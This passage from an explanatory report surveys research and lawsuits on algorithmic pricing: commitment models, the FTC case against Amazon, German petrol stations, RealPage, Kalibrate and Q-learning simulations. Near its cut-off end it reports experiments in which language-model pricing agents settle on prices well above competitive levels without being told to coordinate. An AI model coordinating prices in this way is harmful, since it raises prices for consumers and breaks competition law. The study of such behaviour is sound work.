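A slower response has a smaller effect. If the fast firm's response covers only half of each period, the rival's price settles at 1.33. In one simulation with α at 0.7, prices took about 20 periods to settle, or about three weeks if the rival reprices daily and nearly five months if it reprices weekly. With a well-chosen step size, the rival's price settled in fewer than ten periods on average, whatever the fast firm's speed. Random swings in demand made prices move less smoothly but did not change where they settled on average.

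### What the result depends on

The model has only one fast firm, and Brown and MacKay acknowledge that competitors may race to become faster. Whether that would lower prices depends on commitment. In their 2023 paper, two firms that can reprice equally often and cannot commit charge the competitive price. But if both commit for a while to rules that respond to each other, prices can stay above that level and even reach the collusive price. In a market with one fast firm, adding slow rivals lowers prices only gradually, and with ten of them prices are still 18% above the competitive level.

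Faster programs may not always be more profitable, however. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) analyses programs whose prices move gradually from a high level towards the competitive one. A program that adjusts quickly undercuts its rival sooner, but it also gives the rival a stronger reason to cut, and the high profits along the way disappear faster. A firm can therefore gain by choosing a slower program. This doesn't contradict Brown and MacKay's result, which concerns how soon a program responds to a rival, not how fast it moves towards its own best price. "Faster pricing" is therefore too vague a description of what gives a firm an advantage.

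Brown and MacKay show that the same prices remain an equilibrium even if the rival plans ahead rather than being short-sighted, although there may then be other equilibria. The example suggests why a patient rival might not accept those prices. If the rival charges 1.14 instead of 2.15, its own profit stays at 0.76, while the fast firm's falls from 1.21 to 0.82. A rival that expected the fast firm to rewrite its rule before long could therefore hold out for better terms and lose almost no profit.

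The fast firm's owner must also leave the program alone. A manager who saw the rival charging 2.15 could override the program, cut the price to 1.38 and earn 1.44 for a while. Some software vendors advertise protection from such temptations. Brown and MacKay quote one that tells sellers to "set it and forget it", and another source says that a pricing algorithm "eliminates any rash pricing decisions". Such advertising shows that vendors see a market for hands-off pricing, but not how often managers intervene.

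It is unclear how closely the five retailers fit the model. If A and B take two or three days to respond to a rival that reprices weekly, α is about 0.6 to 0.7. In the example, a fully committed firm needs an α of about 0.5 to earn more than its share of collusive profits, and about 0.8 to push its rival's price above the collusive price, so A and B would be fast enough for a substantial effect. But the slower firm in the example charges only 9% more than a fast firm without commitment, and 11% more than one with full speed and commitment. The gap between A and the two weekly retailers was about 30%, so speed probably isn't the whole explanation.

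None of this shows that any retailer uses a rule with a target price for its rival. In Gelman (2026), *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?*, MacKay said the research had not explored which companies use the practice, but thought it "quite possible" that it happens in several industries, including online retail and petrol. A legal settlement that slowed one Australian petrol retailer's reactions provides some field evidence that unequal speed raises prices, but the evidence for the combined effect of speed and commitment comes from the model.

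A marketplace could encourage this combination, because it controls how often sellers may reprice and what software they may use. Brown and MacKay calculated which settings a marketplace would choose if only one of two sellers had a pricing program. A marketplace that valued customers' gains at least as highly as sellers' profits would allow neither a speed advantage nor commitment. One that cared only about the sellers' joint profits would allow an α of about 0.8. If the marketplace were itself the seller with the program and cared only about its own profit, it would give itself full speed and full commitment.

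### The allegations against Amazon

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon, and 18 states and Puerto Rico are now suing alongside it. Two of the allegations concern automated pricing. The FTC has not proved either of them, and Amazon denies wrongdoing.

The FTC accuses Amazon of using a tool called Project Nessie to manipulate other online stores' pricing algorithms into raising prices. According to the complaint, quoted in *Anticompetitive Interdependence in "Gullible" Pricing Algorithms* (Schwartz, 2026), Amazon built the tool to predict how likely it was that those stores "would follow an Amazon price increase".

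If the allegation is true, the rivals committed themselves through their programs, unlike in Brown and MacKay's model of coercion. A store might set its program to match Amazon's prices so that it never loses customers to an Amazon price cut, but the same rule makes the store follow Amazon's increases. Amazon would then resemble the resetting sellers in Musolff's data.

In Brown and MacKay's example, a firm that raises its price from 1.00 to 2.00 increases its profit from 0.75 to 1.00 if its rival matches the new price, but sells nothing if the rival stays at 1.00. A tool that could predict whether a rival's program will follow a price increase would therefore be valuable.

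The part of American antitrust law that forbids agreements is hard to apply to such conduct, since a store can follow Amazon's price without agreeing to anything. The FTC relies instead on a "standalone" claim under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which it rarely uses against conduct that other antitrust statutes don't condemn. In September 2024, the court refused Amazon's request to dismiss this claim, a ruling Schwartz considers an important victory for the agency. The ruling means only that the allegations would break the law if they were true.

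In the same round of rulings, however, Judge John Chun granted part of Amazon's motion to dismiss the FTC's case, according to Courthouse News's *Federal judge issues sealed order in Amazon antitrust case*. In March 2025, the legal news service Law360 reported the permanent dismissal of New Jersey's and Pennsylvania's state-law claims over what it called Amazon's price hike project.

The other allegation concerns sellers who charge less elsewhere. *Price Fixing* (Rhodes, 2026) describes an October 2026 motion in which the FTC says that Amazon's contracts expressly prohibited sellers from discounting outside Amazon until 2019. The FTC also says that since 2015 Amazon has used a mechanism called SC-FOD, which disqualifies a seller's offer from the Buy Box if Amazon finds a lower price on another site. The FTC and the states say that Amazon's pricing rules cost American consumers more than $11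 billion a year.

Suppose a seller charges $20 on Amazon and could profitably charge $18 on its own website, where it pays lower fees. If it loses the Buy Box because of the lower price, it loses most of its Amazon orders. Unless its own website gets unusually many orders, it will earn more by charging $20 there too. Customers who never use Amazon then pay the higher price, which is why the FTC speaks of an "artificial pricing floor" across online shops.

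This alleged rule is closer than Project Nessie to Brown and MacKay's model, because a program detects a low price and responds with a penalty that the seller can anticipate. The response could also be fast. In a passage of the complaint that Brown and MacKay cite, the FTC says Amazon estimates that it can detect price changes for thousands of popular products almost anywhere on the internet within hours. But the penalty in the model is a price cut, which benefits customers while it lasts and limits what the fast firm earns. Taking away the Buy Box may cost Amazon very little if another seller offers the same product.

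Amazon says its pricing rules are about customer trust, according to Rhodes. The company has called the whole suit "wrong on the facts and on the law", OPB reported in *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025). Sellers told Knox that Amazon's fees and policies had become even worse since the suit began (*Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, 2026).

Judge Chun has scheduled the trial to start on March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025). He will decide the case without a jury, and this trial will cover only whether Amazon is liable. The date could still move. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute between Amazon and the FTC over whether to keep that date, after a California judge called a January start for a related case unrealistic. Rhodes still gave March 29 as of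 November 30, 2026.

Amazon's internal records may provide the most useful evidence about automated commitment, because they could show whether the company expected other programs to follow its price increases. Law360's case timeline, *Federal Trade Commission et al v. Amazon.com Inc*, covers the dispute over these records. The FTC accused Amazon of hiding evidence by using self-deleting messages, which Amazon denied. In July 2026, Judge Chun ordered Amazon to hand over several documents it had withheld as confidential legal advice, and called for a new review of the others.

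## Do prices rise when competitors adopt pricing software?

The evidence from Amazon and the large retailers mostly concerns one seller whose software gives it an advantage over another. Germany's petrol stations let researchers study what happens when neighbouring competitors all use pricing software. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that in places with two or three stations, margins (the pump price minus the wholesale price) rose only if every station adopted the software.

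### How the researchers found the adopters

Since August 2013, German gas stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time, so that drivers can find cheap fuel. These reports gave the researchers a detailed price history for every station in the country, but did not show which stations had bought pricing software.

Pricecast Fuel, from the Danish company a2i Systems, was one of the pricing programs on sale in Germany by 2017. According to Assad and colleagues' working paper of September 2020, the program trains on a station's past sales, competitors' prices and conditions such as the weather. It then sets prices and adjusts its calculations based on the resulting sales. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov, report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2023) that, according to developers, a large majority of customers let such programs run without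 human intervention. If so, station owners rarely override the software, as an automated commitment requires.

To identify adopters, the researchers looked for abrupt changes in four aspects of each station's pricing:

- the number of price changes per day
- the speed of its response to a competitor's price change
- its response to sudden changes in the price of crude oil
- its response to local weather

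For each measure, they found the week in which the station's behaviour changed most clearly. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

The method can misclassify stations. A manager without software might start changing prices more often because a neighbour's program does. The September 2020 draft argues that this was not a serious problem, since in many two-station markets only one station showed the breaks.

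### Why the brand's headquarters matters

Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect their margins. For example, a skilled manager might be more likely to buy it but might earn higher margins even without it, and a manager facing new competition might buy it because margins are falling.

The researchers therefore used an instrument, a variable that makes adoption more likely but affects the station's margin in no other way. Most German stations belong to a brand such as Aral or Shell. When headquarters supports a new technology with subsidies or training, more of the brand's stations adopt it, for reasons unrelated to any one station's manager or location. The researchers could not observe headquarters' decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as their instrument.

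The instrument would fail if headquarters changed something else about its stations' pricing at the same time. As a check, Assad and colleagues instead used the quality of local broadband as the instrument, because the software needs a fast connection. This gave similar but somewhat larger estimates in their working paper of December 2020.

### What happened to margins

Clark and Ershov put the average effect of adoption at about 15% of the margin. The average hides large differences between markets.

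| Stations in the market | Which stations adopted | Effect on margins |
|---|---|---|
| One | The only station | No significant change |
| Two or three | Some | No increase |
| Two or three | All | Increase of 30% to almost 40% |

The last figure is uncertain because the researchers' own summaries differ. Clark and Ershov gave "almost 40 percent" once the journal had accepted the article, but MSI's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), which announces a talk by Ershov after publication, gives 30%. In the December 2020 draft, a similar increase of 38% amounted to 3.2 cents a litre. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on AI safety, still uses the 28% and 9% from the September 2020 draft.

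According to the December 2020 draft, margins in two-station markets began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing software. The data end in December 2018, so they include only about six months of higher margins for a market where both stations adopted in mid-2017.

### Three explanations for the same increase

Pricing software can raise margins in at least three ways, and a rise in the average margin does not distinguish between them.

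| Explanation | Who should gain | What else should appear |
|---|---|---|
| Better forecasting | Any adopter, including a station with no competitors | Prices that follow demand and costs more closely |
| Tacit coordination between separate programs | Competitors that have all adopted | Changes in how they respond to each other, perhaps after a period of learning |
| Delegation to a common adviser | Competitors that use the same supplier | Prices that rise with the supplier's share of the market |

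Better forecasting alone does not explain the German results well. It should also have raised margins at stations with no competitors and at stations that were the only adopter in their market, but margins at those stations did not rise. In the December 2020 draft, the highest prices at stations without competitors fell after adoption.

Tacit coordination fits the evidence better. Once both stations in a market had adopted pricing software, each became more likely to match the other's price cuts immediately, but no more likely to follow its increases. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. Assad and colleagues conclude that the programs learned that undercutting is unprofitable, as it is against a shop that copies its rival's price.

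The evidence of punishment is weaker. Matching a price cut may be a station's most profitable reply, so it does not meet Dorner's standard of costly punishment. The year's delay is consistent with learning, but a software update could also have caused it.

The lack of any effect when only one station adopted the software does not fit well with Brown and MacKay's model, in which one fast firm is enough to raise both firms' prices. German stations could already change prices during the day without the software, so adopting it may have given a station a smaller speed advantage than a retailer has over a rival that reprices weekly.

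Nobody outside the stations and their suppliers knows which rules the programs followed, or whether competing stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov therefore call for a census of petrol-pricing software. In *An Economic Test for an Unlawful Agreement*, Harrington (2024) treats the German stations as competitors using a common supplier, a2i, and says that nobody has yet documented learning programs reaching supracompetitive prices in actual markets. The German study therefore supports the claim that competition softened when all competitors adopted pricing software, but it cannot show whether the cause was tacit coordination or the common supplier. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that even in simulations, where researchers can see the programs, they disagree about whether high prices reflect coordination or programs that experiment too little.

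### What a shared supplier wants

A shop that writes its own pricing program wants to earn more from its customers, while a software company wants to earn more from selling programs. The company also knows that its program will compete against itself if neighbouring shops buy it. Harrington shows that the company's incentive to make the program compete less fiercely depends on whether the shops decide together to buy it.

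The earlier two-shop example extends to many shops. Each sells *a* − 2*p* + *q* items a day, where *q* is now the average price of the other shops. Demand is weak (*a* = 24) on half of all days and strong (*a* = 36) on the rest. A shop without a program cannot tell which kind of day it is, so it charges the same price every day.

| How the shops set prices | Weak demand | Strong demand | Average price | Average daily profit |
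|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programs | $10 | $10 | $10 | $200 |
| Each shop writes its own program | $8 | $12 | $10 | $208 |
| All buy the same program independently | $7 | $13 | $10 | $209 |
| All agree to buy the same program | $12 | $18 | $15 | $234 |

If the supplier sold the last of these programs to shops that decide independently, a shop that refused to buy it could charge $11.25 every day while the others charged $15 on average, and it would earn about $253. Buyers would earn only $234 before paying for the program, so no shop would want to buy it. High prices help the shops that don't buy at least as much as those that do, and the supplier cannot charge for that benefit. It can sell the ability to adjust to demand, so it offers a program that makes prices vary more but leaves the average at the competitive price.

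If the shops decide together, each compares $234 with the $200 it would earn if no shop used the program. The supplier then acts as a cartel manager. If only half of the shops join, they charge about $12 on average, so the price rises as more shops join.

Harrington proposes this difference as a test for courts. If the average price users charge rises with the share of competitors that have adopted the software, this is evidence that users coordinated their decisions to adopt it. Buying the software is itself weak evidence of coordination, because a program that forecasts demand can be worth buying even if no rival has one. Harrington discloses that, after starting the study, he began working for a defendant in a lawsuit over hotel-pricing software.

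Harrington's test assumes that the supplier designs the price increase. But prices would also rise with adoption if separate learning programs coordinated tacitly, without anyone agreeing to anything. The German results would therefore pass the test without proving an agreement.

### RealPage and apartment rents

RealPage is an American company whose software forecasts demand from lease and vacancy data that landlords supply, then recommends a rent for each type of apartment. The landlord's staff can reject a recommendation, so the firmness of the commitment depends on how regularly they accept. A setting that accepts recommendations automatically makes the commitment firmer.

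A RealPage executive, asked about the software's role in a 14.5% rise in Nashville rents, answered, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly" (Sethi 2026, *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*). The remark shows what the company was willing to claim for its product, but it does not measure the software's effect on rents.

Calder-Wang and Kim (2023), quoted by Harrington, compared buildings that used pricing software with others in the same market. Buildings with the software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in busts, as better forecasting would predict. But where more buildings used it, rents were higher for both users and non-users. In Harrington's model, better forecasting alone would not raise the average rent, so the higher rents suggest reduced competition. If users competed less, non-users' rents would rise too, because a landlord can charge more when nearby buildings become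 more expensive. The higher rents do not show whether landlords agreed to reduce competition, and landlords may also be more likely to buy the software in cities where they expect rents to rise.

Tenants sued RealPage and several landlords in October 2022. They alleged that the landlords had agreed to let RealPage's program set their rents and to stagger lease end dates so that too many apartments would not come onto the market at once. The staggering matters as evidence because it is harder to explain by each landlord's wish for better forecasts than the use of the program is.

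The US Department of Justice and several states brought their own case in August 2024. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data on rents and leases, knowing its software would use the data to recommend prices to their rivals, and that this aligned the landlords' rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

The department announced a settlement in November 2025, in which RealPage admitted no wrongdoing. Its main terms require RealPage to:

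- stop using competitors' confidential data when the software calculates a rent
- train its models only on confidential data that is at least 12 months old
- remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' prices
- accept a monitor appointed by the court

The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) distinguishes between sharing a program's code and sharing its data, though competitors may do both. The settlement mostly restricts shared data, and competing landlords may still buy the same program. The OECD notes that a common program does not necessarily restrict competition if it optimises prices for each user independently, and Harrington's model gives the same result as long as landlords buy the program independently. Despite the settlement, several state attorneys general were still suing RealPage and property managers in June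 2026.

Of the three explanations, the rent data support better forecasting and some loss of competition. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits attribute that loss to a common adviser. The evidence for this is stronger than in Germany because the supplier is known and the plaintiffs can describe the data it pooled.

### Kalibrate and Californian petrol

On June 22, 2026, drivers filed a proposed class action in federal court in Sacramento over a fuel-pricing program from Kalibrate. The defendants include BP, Marathon, Circle K and Walmart, and together they operate more than 1,700 stations in California. PYMNTS's *California Consumers Sue Gas Stations Over AI Price Fixing* (2026) describes the case as one of the first under a new state law on shared pricing algorithms.

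The drivers allege that stations gave Kalibrate their confidential cost and sales data and let it make their pricing decisions. They also say Kalibrate warned stations of a "downward spiral" to discourage them from undercutting competitors, according to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026). Kalibrate and the station operators had not responded to requests for comment when that report appeared.

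The alleged features include a "restoration" tool that helps nearly all the stations in an area raise their prices by a large amount at about the same time. A seller on Amazon loses sales when it resets its price, but stations that raised prices together would avoid that loss, which is the main reason to hesitate before an increase. If the plaintiffs can prove that stations knowingly used the tool together, that would be evidence of explicit collusion through a common adviser, and the increases could be explained without forecasting or tacit coordination.

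The complaint alleges overcharges of up to 22 cents a gallon for petrol and 33 cents for diesel. It also cites research that found fuel-pricing software raised prices by about 6 cents a gallon on average, and by up to 30 cents where many stations used it. This pattern resembles the German one and is hard to interpret for the same reason: prices could also rise with adoption because separate programs learned to stop undercutting each other. The case that a common adviser raised prices therefore depends more on Kalibrate's records than on pump prices. Canada's Competition Bureau (2024) obtained a court order for such records in an investigation of Kalibrate's pricing guidance, and said at the time that it had not concluded there was any wrongdoing.

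## Do self-learning programs learn to punish price cuts?

A seller who picks an undercutting rule from a repricer's menu knows what the program will do, whereas a self-learning program works out its own rule from the profits its prices bring in. If two such programs learned to retaliate against price cuts, they could keep prices high without anyone programming a threat or agreeing to anything. Almost all the evidence on whether this happens comes from simulations, most of which use a method called Q-learning.

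### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table of values. Each row is a situation, such as the prices two shops charged yesterday, and each column is a price the program could charge today. Each entry is an estimate of the total profit that will follow from charging that price in that situation, with later profits counting for less. The program usually charges the price with the highest value in the current row. Occasionally it explores by charging a random price instead, and it does this less often over time.

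After each day, the program updates only the entry it has just used:

new value = (1 − λ) × old value + λ × (today's profit + δ × highest value in the next row)

The learning rate, λ, is the weight given to new experience, and the discount factor, δ, is the value of tomorrow's profit relative to today's. Retaliation affects the last term. If days of low profit tend to follow a price cut, the values in the next row fall, which lowers the value of cutting.

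Suppose the two shops that each sell 30 − 2*p* + *q* items a day can charge only $10 or $14. Their daily profits are as follows.

| | Rival charges $10 | Rival charges $14 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $10 | $200 | $240 |
| Shop charges $14 | $168 | $224 |

On any single day a shop earns more by charging $10, but both shops earn more when both charge $14 than when both charge $10. Let λ be 0.15 and δ be 0.95. Both shops charged $14 yesterday, and one shop's program assigns a value of 4,200 to cutting to $10 and 4,150 to staying at $14, so it cuts and earns $240 that day. Suppose the highest value in the next row is 4,000, the value of earning $200 a day forever. The value of cutting becomes 0.85 × 4,200 + 0.15 × (240 + 0.95 × 4,000) = 4,176. After two more such cuts it falls to 4,138, which is below 4,150, so the program stays at $14.

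A program can learn to charge $14 after a day when both shops charged the same price, and $10 otherwise. Game theorists call this strategy win-stay, lose-shift. If both shops follow it, a shop that cuts its price gains $16 on the first day and loses $24 on the second, when both charge $10. Then both return to $14.

### The founding simulation

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let pairs of Q-learning programs compete in a simulated market. Two firms sold similar products that cost 1 to make. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the collusive price about 1.92, and the programs could choose among 15 prices from just below the competitive price to just above the collusive one. Each program remembered only the two prices from the previous period, so it had 225 possible situations and a table of 3,375 entries, one for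 each price in each situation. A session ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 periods, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting.

The researchers measured success by profit gain, a scale on which competitive profits are 0% and collusive profits are 100%. The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast the programs learned and how long they explored. In the setting they studied most closely, it was 85%. For the two shops, a gain of 85% would mean about $221 a day each, compared with $200 under competition and $225 under collusion. The gain fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

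The programs might charge high prices only because they hadn't learned that undercutting is profitable. To check, Calvano and colleagues made one program cut its price for one period after it had finished learning, then let it follow its own strategy again. Where both programs had settled at 1.78, the other program lowered its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level after five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's discounted profit by 3% to 4% on average. After a small cut, both programs charged even less than the cut price, which is hard to explain if prices were merely drifting back to their old level.

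However, the retaliation was mild. In this market the most profitable reply to a price of 1.55 is about 1.51, so a program that drops to 1.54 gives up very little compared with ordinary competition. This does not meet Dorner's standard of costly punishment.

Two other checks support the idea that threats matter. Programs without memory, which cannot retaliate, made only modest gains. When the programs cared much less about future profits (a δ of 0.35), the gain dropped to 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could come from the gaps between the available prices.

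### Programs that take turns

Competing programs rarely change their prices at the same time. Klein (2021), in *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, therefore simulated two sellers of identical goods taking turns to set prices. Each price lasts two periods, so it works as a brief commitment that the rival can see and respond to. The programs need no memory beyond the rival's current price.

When the programs could choose among seven prices, 667 of 1,000 pairs reached prices that were above the competitive benchmark and that neither program could profitably undercut. Of these pairs, 241 reached the collusive price. When Klein forced one program in each of those pairs to cut its price, a price war followed, and then the price jumped back up. The program that had cut its price lost money overall.

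With 25 possible prices, hardly any pairs reached such an equilibrium. Most fell into Edgeworth cycles in which one program made every price increase and the other benefited. The programs learned roughly the same roles as the resetter and the undercutter on Amazon, without being given those rules as options.

### Can anyone wait that long?

The programs of Calvano and colleagues took about 850,000 periods to settle at a mid-range setting. The median price in Musolff's Amazon data lasted about 17 minutes. If each period were that long, learning would take about 27 years.

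den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, explain why the process is so slow, using a version of the same market with only two prices. While a rival still picks many of its prices at random, there is little point in rewarding or punishing it. Win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only after about 12,300 periods, when the share of random choices has fallen below 29%. By then the programs seldom happen to try the high price at the same time, which they must do to discover that it pays. Faster learning doesn't solve the problem. When exploration faded ten times as fast, the share of pairs that learned to punish price cuts fell from 46% to 16%.

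They also question whether a firm would benefit. With a discount factor δ of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the total the firm is trying to maximise, and during those periods its program is still choosing almost every price at random. A firm that reprices every few minutes is unlikely to discount the future so steeply. But Q-learning works poorly when δ is very close to 1, and the learned threats disappeared at such values in the two-price simulations.

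Calvano and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. Profits began to rise long before the programs settled, and firms could train their programs in a simulated market first. To test such training, the researchers paired trained programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what the programs had learned was specific to their old partner. The gain then recovered in less than a tenth of the original time, although at Amazon's pace that might still be a year or more. Training also has to resemble the real market. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that a study by Eschenbaum and co-authors found collusion broke down when programs moved from their training market to a different one.

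### Threats or failed exploration?

Critics also doubt that a forced price cut can reveal a threat. Den Boer and colleagues constructed a counterexample that also works in the two-shop market. Suppose both shops charge $10 on the day after shop A undercuts shop B, and $14 on every other day. If a researcher makes A cut its price, both shops charge $10 the next day and then return to $14, exactly as under win-stay, lose-shift. But A never reacts when B undercuts it. B could earn $240 every day by undercutting A, instead of $224, and the high price lasts only because B's program hasn't learned this. Forcing B to cut its price instead would have exposed the mistake.

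In their own two-price simulations, a little under half of the pairs of programs learned strategies in which retaliation made undercutting unprofitable. Yet both programs charged the high price about 75% of the time, which means that many of the high prices did not depend on such strategies.

Calvano and colleagues ran a second test that avoids this problem. They calculated each program's best possible reply to the other's final strategy. In about half of the sessions in their main setting, both programs were already playing their best replies. Undercutting would have lost money in those sessions, so some kind of retaliation must have been holding prices up. In many of the other sessions, they say, a program missed its best reply only because of the gaps between available prices, and the average loss was 0.2%. The two sides' figures are therefore closer than their conclusions. Perhaps half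 of these simulated pairs learn genuine threats, and a good part of the rest reach high prices some other way.

The most likely other cause of high prices is that the programs explore too little. According to den Boer and colleagues, Abada and Lambin suggested this as one cause of "seemingly collusive" prices after simulating firms that buy, store and resell in a market modelled on energy trading. Epivent and Lambin also found price patterns that looked more like a failure to compete than like collusion. Bichler and colleagues describe later work by Abada and co-authors in which Q-learning programs that explored enough did not collude.

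The results of Calvano and colleagues point the other way. Their programs tended to make the largest gains where they had explored a lot, although too much exploration eventually reduced them. If too little exploration caused the high prices, more of it should have lowered them. These findings may be compatible, because the programs in the 2020 study always stopped exploring in the end, whereas a program that keeps trying low prices repeatedly interrupts the high ones.

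The outcome also depends on what a program learns from. Ordinary Q-learning uses only the profit from the price actually charged. When Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had programs also use what the other prices would have earned, prices became competitive, according to den Boer and colleagues. In the two-shop market, such a program charging $14 would immediately calculate that $10 would have brought in $240 instead of $224. A seller needs an estimate of demand to make that comparison, and some commercial software, including RealPage's, already forecasts demand.

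Programs in more recent simulations still learn collusive strategies in some settings. In *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks*, Ye (2025) gave competing Q-learning programs demand information from a common third party. When the programs placed a high weight on future profits, they charged the same supracompetitive price whether demand was weak or strong. Harrington's model of a shared forecasting program instead predicts that prices will vary more with demand. Unusually rigid prices among firms that share good demand data might therefore be a sign of coordination.

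### How prices can rise without any threat

Programs that experiment at the same time can distort each other's results. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Frontiers*, simulated sellers whose programs try whichever price might still turn out to be best. Klein explains that when sales figures contain little random noise, both programs rate the same prices as promising and test them at the same time.

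In the two-shop market, if the shops always switch between $10 and $14 together, each earns $200 at $10 and $224 at $14, and learns to charge $14. If each instead experiments independently and tries both prices equally often, a shop earns an average of $220 at $10 and $196 at $14, and learns to undercut. The programs in the first case learn the higher price without any strategy for punishing price cuts, because their data never include a cut by only one shop. The effect may be fragile, since a similar result for a simpler learning rule disappeared after small changes to the firms' profits.

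Sellers can also misjudge their customers by ignoring competitors. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study sellers that estimate demand only from their own prices and sales. In the two-shop market, a shop that raises its price by $1 loses two sales a day if its rival's price stays the same, but only one if the rival happens to raise its price by $1 too. In the second case, the shop underestimates how much its customers care about price. Let *r* be the average change in the rival's price that accompanies a $1 increase in the shop's own price. If *r* is the same for both shops and stays constant, their prices settle at 30/(3 − *r*) dollars. This is the competitive price of $10 when *r* is 0, $12 when *r* is 0.5, and the collusive price of $15 when *r* is 1.

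Wu and Zeevi find that when sellers gradually stop experimenting, *r* can settle at many different values, so the same programs in the same market may end up near the competitive price in one run and near the collusive price in another. In simulations where both sellers reduced their experiments on the same schedule, most pairs ended up above the competitive price. When one seller experimented much more than the other, prices stayed close to the competitive level.

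A seller can also deliberately lead a learning rival to charge more without any threat, as Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved. Suppose two sellers offer an identical item that costs nothing to make, and each customer will pay up to $16 and buys from the cheaper seller. The first seller charges $4 half of the time, $8 a quarter of the time and $16 a quarter of the time, at random and regardless of what the second seller does. The second seller's program now finds that undercutting each of these prices pays almost the same:

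| Second seller's price | Chance of a sale | Average earnings per customer |
|---|---|---|
| $3.99 | 100% | $3.99 |
| $7.99 | 50% | about $4 |
| $15.99 | 25% | about $4 |

If the first seller charges $16 slightly more often, $15.99 becomes clearly the best choice, and the program settles on that price. Each seller then earns about $4 per customer, and customers pay about $8 on average. Ordinary competition between them would drive the price to almost zero.

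Once the rival is at $15.99, the first seller could charge $15.98 and win every customer, but the learning program would then cut its price too. The strategy works only if the first seller sticks to it, so the strategy is fixed even though the price keeps changing.

### Choosing a learning program is a commitment

The owner of a learning program decides what information it stores, which prices it may try and how quickly it stops experimenting, but doesn't set the prices directly. If the owner seldom changes these settings, they determine for a long time how the program responds to rivals. A competitor who knows the settings can plan around them, as the seller with the random prices does.

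Most simulations give both firms the same program and never let either switch. This is the main objection in the 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*. The simulated competitors are "committed" to the same algorithm, settings and starting time, even though the first alternative the researchers tried earns more against that algorithm. They argue that so much synchronisation would probably require an explicit cartel agreement. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs were hard to exploit once they had finished learning, but left open whether a rival could exploit them during the long learning period.

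Wu and Zeevi model the choice of pricing program as a game. Among sellers who ignore rivals' prices, the one who experiments most estimates demand most accurately, which puts the others at a disadvantage and gives each seller a reason to experiment more. If they all keep experimenting indefinitely, prices move to the competitive level, and the constant experiments reduce everyone's revenue. A seller whose program includes rivals' prices avoids this loss and earns the competitive revenue whatever the others choose. In this model, every seller should pick such a program, and high prices do not last.

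Not every such game ends in competition. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues find conditions under which one firm chooses a learning program, its rival chooses a simple fixed rule, and neither wants to switch. Simple rules could raise prices in markets with up to five sellers, where learning programs alone typically failed to. Similarly, in Brown and MacKay's example, a firm that always undercuts by a fixed percentage leads a learning rival to charge more. Whether high prices last may therefore depend less on how well a program learns than on whether its owner has a reason to replace it.

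### What a field test would need

All these results about what programs learn come from simulations or mathematical models. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices, and Klein presents it only as a proof of concept. The German petrol study could not establish what the stations' programs had learned, because the researchers did not see inside them.

Coordination between learning programs does not always raise prices. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated sellers whose programs chose both prices and advertising bids. When customers found searching difficult, the programs coordinated on low bids, and the savings brought prices below the competitive level. In Amazon data for more than 2,000 search terms, prices were likewise lower where searching was difficult and pricing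 algorithms were common. But Zhao and Berman had to infer the use of algorithms from prices that moved together, so the data do not show what any program had learned.

A field test would first need records of which program each seller used, when the seller switched it on, what it stored in memory and which prices it could try. Researchers would also need the sellers' costs to tell whether undercutting would have been profitable. With access to the code, they could do some of the work outside the market. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities demand suspect programs and test them in a close replica of the industry.

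In the market itself, researchers could lower one seller's price on randomly chosen days and compare the rival program's response with its most profitable reply. They would have to test both sellers this way, because testing only one can produce the false alarm that den Boer and colleagues described. They should also try price increases and lasting cuts. They could also run the same programs without access to rivals' past prices for a randomly chosen group of products. If those prices stayed just as high, retaliation could not be what kept them high.

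## Do language models that set prices coordinate without being told to?

Q-learning programs can need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on a strategy. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can start setting prices as soon as its owner describes the task in plain words. In experiments since late 2023, pairs and groups of language models have often settled on prices well above the competitive level without being told to coordinate, sometimes within a few dozen periods. All the experiments used simulated markets.

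### Two sellers and a short instruction

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 compete in the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learning. The competitive price there is about 1.47 and the collusive price about 1.92. Each run lasted 300 periods, and in every period each model received:

- an instruction to maximise its owner's long-run profit
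- its cost per unit and a price ceiling
- both sellers' prices, and its own sales and profits, for the last 100 periods
- the notes it had written in the previous period

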